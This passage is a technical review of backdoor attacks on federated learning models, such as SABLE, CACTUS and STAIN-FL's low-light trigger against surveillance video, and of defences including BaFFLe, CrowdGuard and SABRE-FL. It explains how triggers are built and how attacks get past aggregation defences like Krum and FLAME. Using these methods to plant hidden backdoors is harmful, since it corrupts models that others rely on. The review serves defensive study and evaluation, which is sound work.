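A natural correlation could still help the backdoor without causing errors by itself. White near the face might move the model's score towards "blond", but not far enough to change the answer, so the backdoor would have to move it less. Running an unattacked model on the same edited photographs would show how far its scores move, but the study reports no such test.

If this explanation is right, low light would also work better as a trigger for the label "normal" when most of the honest agencies' night footage is uneventful.

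The attack's success also depends heavily on the rest of the set-up. Under MultiKrum, SABLE with black sunglasses and the label "black hair" succeeded 97.7% of the time in this study, compared with 84.5% for SABLE with sunglasses and the same label in the earlier experiments on the same task and network. That 13.2-point gap is larger than almost all of the colour effects.

### A backdoor without false labels

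The attacks described so far all depend on mislabelled images, which an auditor with access to the client's data could find. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) describes a clean-label attack, which keeps every stored label correct. In its speech task, a model recognises spoken commands, and the attacker wants the trigger, a cough, to make the model output "stop".

The attacker starts with recordings of "stop" and copies of them with a cough mixed in. All of them really do contain the word "stop", so their labels are correct. If h(x) is the network's internal representation of recording x, the effect of the cough is

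d = h("stop" with a cough) − h("stop").

The attacker averages d over several pairs and adds it to the representation of another word, such as "go". It then trains the model to classify h("go") + d as "stop". If someone later coughs while saying "go", the resulting representation should be close to h("go") + d, so the model should classify it as "stop".

The term "clean-label" applies only to the stored recordings. During training, the attacker still attaches the label "stop" to an altered representation of "go". The attacker must therefore control the client's training software and could not carry out the attack by supplying data alone.

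Feng and Stiller tested CACTUS in decentralised federated learning, which has no central server. Each participant, or node, sends its model to its neighbours and combines the models it receives. The main experiments used ten nodes with IID data, all connected to one another, and three were malicious.

There were three tasks besides speech. In the first, a text model sorted headlines about the war in Ukraine by point of view, and the trigger was a phrase such as a reference to a source. In the second, a malware detector read measurements from small computers, and the trigger moved five of those measurements towards normal values. The third was classifying hair colour, with sunglasses as the trigger. The table gives CACTUS's success rates in per cent. DnC and Sentinel are two further defences.

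| Aggregation rule | Speech | Text | Malware | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 95.4 | 78.2 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Median | 87.5 | 78.2 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| Trimmed Mean | 95.5 | 78.6 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| Krum | 0.5 | 78.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| MultiKrum | 0.4 | 28.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| DnC | 2.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| FLAME | 85.5 | 79.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| FLTrust | 1.5 | 73.7 | 25.9 | 32.7 |
| Sentinel | 92.7 | 79.5 | 35.0 | 3.6 |
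| Mean | 51.2 | 71.1 | 25.7 | 20.3 |

The headline result is a mean backdoor success rate of 51.2% on speech across nine rules, but the backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time under five rules and 2% of the time or less under the other four. On speech, clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the model without an attack.

Krum and MultiKrum stopped CACTUS on every task except text. Feng and Stiller then limited the length of the malicious updates to suit Krum. This raised the attack's success rate on speech from 0.5% to 34.1% under Krum, but lowered it to 0.7% or less under every other aggregation rule. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the other participants use would therefore have to guess, and the attack could fail if the guess is wrong.

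The high rates on text are hard to interpret. CACTUS did worse on text, on average, than two other attacks, Batman (76.1%) and the basic poisoning method BadNets (75.6%). Headlines with the point of view that the attacker wanted may refer to sources more often, in which case an unattacked model would also often choose that label. Feng and Stiller trained models without an attack and report their clean accuracy on speech, but not how often those models gave the attacker's label to triggered inputs.

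CACTUS also depended on many malicious nodes in a small network. On speech, its mean success rate was 1.1% with one malicious node in ten and 81.6% with five. With 30% of nodes malicious, the rate fell from 51.2% in a network of ten to 6.0% in a network of 50. When the nodes' data differed strongly, the rate was 11.3%, but the model also performed much worse on clean data, where its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 64.7%. An attack on agencies with very different footage might run into the same problem.

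### Two results for the same attack

Feng and Stiller also ran SABLE on the hair-colour task. The attack succeeded 4.3% of the time under FedAvg and 4.9% on average across the nine rules. Herath and colleagues had measured an 81.3% success rate under FedAvg with the same network and the same kind of trigger.

The missing server cannot explain the difference, because when every node receives every other node's model and averages them all, each node computes the same average that a server would. The share of attackers doesn't explain the difference either, since that share was slightly higher in the test where SABLE failed.

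The length of training might explain why the two studies report different results for SABLE. Feng and Stiller trained for only 20 rounds, whereas the colour study trained for 200. In Feng and Stiller's comparison, BadNets did no better than SABLE, at 4.5% under FedAvg. That is surprisingly low for an attack with three malicious nodes out of ten, and suggests that something in the set-up held back all the comparison attacks. They may have had to use the same correctly labelled data as CACTUS, but Feng and Stiller do not say whether they could use false labels. Until someone repeats the comparison, neither study's figure is a good guide to how SABLE would perform elsewhere.

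Several attacked models classified fewer than 3% of people in sunglasses as black-haired, so sunglasses alone rarely seem to cause this error. SABLE's original results had no baseline, but if the baseline was similarly low, nearly all of the 81.3% came from the backdoor. This estimate is rough because the two groups edited and selected their photographs separately.

### Artificial triggers get past the same defences

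Large comparisons of attacks and defences still tend to leave out natural triggers. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, includes six backdoor attacks that use fixed patterns, patterns optimised to evade defences, or manipulated gradients. In all six, the attacker inserts the trigger into the input at test time rather than using an object or condition already in the scene.

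The benchmark still helps to judge claims about natural triggers, because it shows how well artificial ones can do. With 15% of clients malicious, an attack called IBA, which optimises its trigger, got past all 13 defences on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of at least 68%. It succeeded 78% of the time against MultiKrum and 87% against FLAME, even when all clients had the same kind of data. A high success rate for a sunglasses trigger against the same defences is therefore not evidence that natural triggers evade defences better than artificial ones.

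Differences between clients' data affected attack success more than most changes of trigger did. On German traffic signs, IBA's success rate against MultiKrum was 5% when clients had similar data and 84% when their data differed (non-IID). SABLE's 98.4% success rate on traffic signs also came from clients with non-IID data. Some of the success that Herath and colleagues attribute to natural triggers may instead be due to MultiKrum's poor performance on non-IID data.

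In their benchmark, Bouchiha and colleagues also tested Neurotoxin, whose gradient masking STAIN-FL adapts, on data from smartphone motion sensors with a central server. MultiKrum and FLAME limited its success rate to roughly 16% to 21%, while some other defences, including norm clipping and DeepSight, allowed much higher rates, up to 84%. This suggests that masking alone does not get an update past a good filter. But the result may not apply to STAIN-FL, which uses a much harsher mask and has only four clients, too few for Krum's guarantee.

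### Tested and untested combinations

The next table shows the results for images and video. The pixel-pattern and striped-background results come from the MESAS experiments, and the sunglasses results use ResNet-18. The low-light figures are the peaks that Kaur and colleagues measured for their sparse and continuous attacks. Comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row, because the experiments used different tasks and different shares of attackers. Indoor settings and crowds have no column because nobody has tested them against any of the listed methods, including FedAvg.

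| Server's rule | Pixel pattern | Sunglasses, SABLE | Sunglasses, CACTUS | Striped background | Low light, STAIN-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defence) | 43% | 81% | 32% | 60% | 57% to 77% |
| Trimmed Mean | 44% | 87% | 40% | 60% | Untested |
| Median | 45% | Untested | 46% | 0% | Untested |
| Krum | 84% | Untested | 3% | 80% | Untested |
| MultiKrum | 83% | 85% | 3% | 100% | Untested |
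| Clipping | 43% | Untested | Untested | 60% | Untested |
| Clipping and noise | 61% | Untested | Untested | 0% | Untested |
| FLAME | 79% | 60% | 4% | 60% | Untested |
| FLTrust | 23% | Untested | 33% | 0% | Untested |
| FilterFL | Untested | 88% | Untested | Untested | Untested |

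## How could a contextual backdoor be found?

The most direct way to find a low-light backdoor is to measure how often the shared model misses crimes filmed in low light. Any tester can obtain dark footage, unlike a secret pixel pattern. The server in the experiments by Kaur and colleagues already holds 190 test videos of crimes and accidents. Testing on them requires only the shared model, so it works with secure aggregation, which hides each client's update.

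### Testing by condition

Someone first has to label the test videos by light, setting and crowding. After each training round, the server can then measure the share of crimes the model misses in each group. The warning sign is a rise in missed crimes in dark videos without a similar rise in well-lit ones.

The number of dark videos needed depends on the size of the rise. Suppose the model normally misses a share p₀ of dark crimes, and the server wants to notice a rise to p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The test is one-sided because only a rise matters. The approximate number of videos is

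n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a rise from 20% to 50%, the bracket is (0.658 + 0.421) / 0.3 = 3.60, and its square is 12.9, so about 13 videos suffice. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the bracket is 10.44 and the server needs about 109.

The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples. An exact calculation gives 13 videos only 71% power, and 17 are needed to reach 80%.

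If one in five of the 190 crime videos is dark, the server has 38 dark videos. That is enough to notice the attack at its peak, when the model missed more than half of dark crimes, but a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% would escape notice more often than not. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would require about 420 dark videos. Kaur and colleagues' claim that the backdoor persists for hundreds of rounds concerns error rates of about this size, so their test set is far too small to confirm or refute it.

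These numbers apply only if the normal error rate is already known. If the server has to estimate that rate from a second set of videos, it needs about 31 videos in each set to detect a rise to 50%, and about 231 in each to detect a rise to 30%.

Testing after every round also produces more false alarms. With a 5% limit, 1,000 rounds would produce about 50 false alarms without any attack. The server could wait until the error stays high for several rounds, but it might miss a backdoor that peaks only briefly. Testing the same 38 videos repeatedly does not measure how the model handles other dark footage.

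### When the condition is unknown

A server that doesn't suspect low light in particular has to test many groups. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as dark, indoor and crowded, give eight combinations, and ten conditions give 1,024. If the server tests eight independent groups, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups.

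| Groups tested | False-alarm limit per group | Videos per group for a rise from 20% to 50% | For a rise from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13 | 109 |
| 8 | 0.6% | 23 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 0.005% | 44 | 378 |

The stricter limit only roughly triples the number of videos needed per group, even with 1,024 groups. Filling the groups is harder. Eight groups of 23 need 184 videos of crimes, and the server can fill them all only if its crime videos are spread almost evenly across the groups. With 1,024 groups of 44, it would need about 45,000, but all of UCF-Crime contains only 950 videos of anomalies.

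A less demanding approach is to split the test set in half. An analyst looks for something that the missed crimes in the first half have in common, then tests that one suspicion on the second half with the ordinary 5% limit. The second half would contain about 19 crimes in dark scenes, enough to confirm a rise in the miss rate to 50%. The analyst could still overlook a condition that nobody thought to label.

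A condition can also take several forms. In *Color Matters*, Herath and colleagues point out that most federated defences have been tested against only a few fixed versions of each trigger, so it is unclear whether they work on others with the same meaning. "Low light" could mean dusk, a street at midnight or a room with the lamp off, and a backdoor learned from one might not respond equally to all three. Testing each form separately divides the dark videos again, leaving fewer for each test.

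### Attack or ordinary failure?

A model can have a high error rate in the dark without having been attacked, because dark scenes are hard for any model and honest annotators may have mislabelled them. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument implies that intent cannot be inferred from the data alone, but three comparisons can narrow down the cause.

**A model trained without the suspected client.** Suppose the federation trains a second model without the largest agency, and the two models disagree on 12 of the 38 dark crimes. The model trained with that agency misses the crime in ten of these 12 cases. If the agency made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and that model would miss ten or more of the 12 crimes only 2% of the time. The federation should still repeat both training runs, because two models trained on the same data also differ somewhat by chance.

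If the error doesn't fall, the agency may still be guilty, because leaving it out also removes 300 of the clients' 760 anomalous videos. The second model might miss dark crimes because it was trained on too few of them. Checking all four agencies would take four extra training runs.

**Earlier versions of the shared model** can be compared with the current one without retraining, if the server saved them. If a scene condition is naturally difficult, the model's error under it should be high from the start and fall gradually as the model improves, whereas an attack should make the error rise suddenly. The evidence is weaker when an attack begins early, as in STAIN-FL, where it starts in round 50 of 1,000, because normal training may still be changing the error quickly. If the attacker poisoned training from the first round, there is no clean version to compare with.

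**Matched scenes in good and poor light.** Testing the model on bright and dark videos of the same kind of incident, ideally from the same camera, shows whether it fails because of darkness or because of the type of incident, such as burglary. Testing an earlier model on the same videos also helps to distinguish a backdoor from the ordinary difficulty of dark footage. Suppose the current model misses 57% of crimes in the dark videos and 24% in the bright ones, a gap of 33 points, while the earlier model missed 30% and 22%, a gap of 8. The difficulty of dark footage alone doesn't explain the 25-point increase, because both models were tested on the same videos.

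These comparisons cannot distinguish an attack from honest mislabelling, because in both cases they would trace the fault to the same agency. An auditor inside the agency could check its labels without sending footage to the server, but an attacker might restore the correct labels before the audit. The agency's update could provide better evidence, because honest training on bad labels would not normally produce the many exact zeros that STAIN-FL's mask leaves. However, secure aggregation would hide those zeros from the server.

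### Letting clients vote on the shared model

The agencies together hold more labelled footage than the server does. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients use their own data to vote on each new version of the shared model.

In each round, the server sends the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client runs the models on its own data and records, for every label, how often each model misses it and how often each model assigns it wrongly. The client votes to reject the new model if the latest change in these error rates is an outlier compared with the changes between earlier models. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

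Andreina and colleagues tested this on the striped-wall backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. None of the voting clients had pictures of the trigger, so they could detect the backdoor only through side effects on ordinary pictures. When five votes were needed to reject an update, the clients caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of honest updates. When the server checked updates alone, it rejected 11% to 19% of honest ones.

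The result depends on how many earlier models clients compare. With a history of 30 rounds instead of 20, the clients missed between 20% and 60% of attacks. Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew about the defence and adjusted its update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. Clients and server together caught every such attack, while clients alone missed 11% in one of three set-ups. The miss rates in this test are all multiples of one ninth, so each may come from only nine attacks. Catching nine out of nine is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%.

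In surveillance, the voting agencies would probably have some of their own videos of crimes in low light, which should make a low-light backdoor easier to notice than one triggered by the striped wall. But BaFFLe counts errors by label, not by lighting. The second-largest agency in STAIN-FL has about 88 local test videos. If one in five of its crime videos is dark, it has about nine dark crime videos, and a rise in their miss rate from 20% to 57% adds only three errors. That is 3% to 4% of its test videos, barely more than the normal 2% to 3% fluctuation in accuracy. Counting errors on dark crime videos separately would make the rise clearer, though nine videos are still very few.

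This defence could also start too late to stop STAIN-FL. In their test of early training, Andreina and colleagues turned BaFFLe on only at round 530, because an immature model's errors change too much from round to round. STAIN-FL's attack would have ended long before then. A gradual attack could also get past BaFFLe, because each slightly poisoned model that the clients accept becomes part of the standard for judging the next one.

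### Dishonest votes

Compromised clients can also vote on whether to accept a model. If the server needs five of ten votes to reject a model, four compromised clients cannot block a good one by themselves. But if three compromised clients always vote to accept, five of the seven honest clients must notice a backdoor to stop it.

Andreina and colleagues estimate that a group of ten voters can tolerate three malicious ones even if half of the honest voters fail to recognize a poisoned model. This assumes that honest voters never reject a good model. They also give a stricter condition for when the same share of honest voters may reject good models by mistake. If that share is half, no voting threshold meets the stricter condition.

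If one of four agencies is the attacker, the threshold for rejecting a model has to be two or three votes. If it is two, the attacker can block a good model with the help of one mistaken honest agency. If it is three, all three honest agencies must notice a backdoor to block it, including the smallest, which would have only about three crimes in dark scenes in its local test set.

Agencies could instead report how many dark crimes they tested and how many the model missed. Secure aggregation could add up these counts without revealing any agency's figures, but it would also hide a false report. Suppose the model misses 10 of the three honest agencies' 18 dark crimes, or 56%. If the attacker falsely reports no misses among its 12, the overall miss rate falls to 10 of 30, or 33%.

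### Inspecting each client's model

Voting on final labels can fail if the attacker trains its model to behave normally on ordinary inputs. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, report that BaFFLe failed to stop such an attack, which had an 80% success rate. In their defence, clients inspect every client's model before the server averages the models. The defence compares the outputs of all the network's layers, because a backdoor has to change something inside the network even if ordinary inputs still receive the right labels.

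For each layer, the inspecting client measures the distance between each model's output and the current shared model's output. Suppose the distance is 2.0 for its own model, 2.2 for a second and 3.0 for a third. The client divides the other two distances by its own, which gives 1.1 and 1.5. It then subtracts one from each and squares the results to get 0.01 and 0.25, which makes the third model stand out much more.

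The client averages these values separately for each label and condenses them into one number per model. If statistical tests show that the numbers above and below the median differ too much, the client splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until the tests detect nothing unusual, then sends its verdicts to the server.

Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard mainly on the striped-wall backdoor, with nine malicious clients out of 20. They report that it correctly classified every honest and every poisoned model in almost all of their experiments, including one in which no two clients had pictures from the same class. The exception was the first round of training from scratch, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor had no effect at that stage.

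An inspecting client could learn about other clients' data from their models, so the inspection runs in trusted execution environments, the sealed hardware described earlier. This keeps the models confidential, but a malicious client can still produce false verdicts by feeding false data into its own environment. The server therefore sorts the clients' verdicts into two clusters, keeps the larger one and adopts the most common set of verdicts within it. This works only if most clients are honest.

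Four agencies with one attacker meet that requirement, but with only four models, two of CrowdGuard's five checks could never detect anything. One compares the overall distribution of the two models above the median with that of the two below. With so few values, its p-value cannot fall below 0.33, and CrowdGuard's threshold is 0.01. Another flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, but none of four values can be that far from their mean. The smallest federation that Rieger and colleagues tested had ten clients.

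CrowdGuard might also mistake an honest agency for an attacker if it is the only one that films at night. Rieger and colleagues tested a federation in which 40% of honest clients specialised in the same class, and CrowdGuard rejected none of them. They did not test a federation in which only one client had unusual lighting.

### Detectors that examine image representations

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) looks for backdoors in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from images. The clients adapt the image-and-text model CLIP by training only a short series of numbers added to the text input. Each client also sends embeddings of its training images to the server. A small detector, trained in advance on clean images and images with a trigger, flags suspicious embeddings, and the server excludes the clients with the most flagged embeddings.

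The triggers were invisible noise patterns. On photographs of aircraft, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 93.9% to 7.6%, while FLAME reduced it to 16.4%. The detector did much worse when clients' data differed greatly. In the most uneven split of the aircraft data, the attack success rate was 89.6% with the detector and 81.3% without it.

This approach would not work against STAIN-FL, which changes the labels but not the videos. The compromised agency's embeddings would be the same as if it were honest. A detector trained to flag darkness would instead flag every agency with night cameras. The server also excludes a fixed number of clients each round, so in a federation of four it would exclude at least one agency even when nobody was attacking.

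The table shows which of these detectors researchers have tested on natural triggers. It includes FilterFL, which Herath and colleagues tested against SABLE.

| Detector | What it examines | Natural trigger tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | The shared model's errors on clients' data | Striped wall | Caught every attack in its main test, but failed in Rieger and colleagues' test |
| CrowdGuard | All layers of each client's model | Striped wall | Identified every poisoned model after the first round |
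| FilterFL | What each update adds to the model | Sunglasses, blue cap | SABLE still succeeded 78% to 90% of the time |
| SABRE-FL | Embeddings of clients' images | None | Reduced success to between 1% and 8% for invisible noise in its main tests |

### Removing the backdoor

Excluding the compromised client stops further poisoning but leaves the existing backdoor in the model. The federation also loses the client's honest data, which for the largest agency in STAIN-FL is 38% of the training videos. If the client was wrongly suspected, the model may get worse in the dark because it no longer trains on that agency's night footage.

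The server also has to identify which client to exclude. CrowdGuard flags individual models, but BaFFLe can reject only the whole round, including the honest agencies' updates. If an attacker in a federation of four poisons every round and BaFFLe detects it every time, training stops.

Under secure aggregation, the server could leave out one agency at a time and check when the dark error falls. It should not repeat the same round with and without an agency. If the agencies send the same updates both times, subtracting one total from the other reveals the omitted agency's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

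Returning to an earlier model removes the backdoor if the server has a version from before the attack. The server doesn't need access to individual updates to do this. Old versions take up little space, since the models in the BaFFLe experiments were about 10 megabytes each, and 1,000 of them would take up 10 gigabytes. Lost training is a bigger problem. If the server discovers in round 500 that an attack began in round 50, it loses 450 rounds of work, and the attacker can start again unless the federation has excluded it.

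Retraining on correctly labelled dark crimes doesn't require knowing who caused the fault or whether it was deliberate. Honest agencies can do this on their own footage by giving dark crimes more weight, which works with secure aggregation. In the earlier calculation, with 90 weighted false labels and 92 true ones, the model settled at a 51% probability of classifying a dark crime as anomalous. Doubling the weight of the true labels would raise this to 184/274, or 67%, even while the attack continued, and it should rise further without the attacker.

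The extra weight could also cause more false alarms at night, so the agencies would need to include uneventful dark videos as well. If the server joins in the retraining, it must hold back some of its dark test videos so that it can fairly check whether the repair worked. Retraining repairs the model only for the conditions that someone has thought to include, so a backdoor triggered by crowds could survive any amount of extra training on dark footage.
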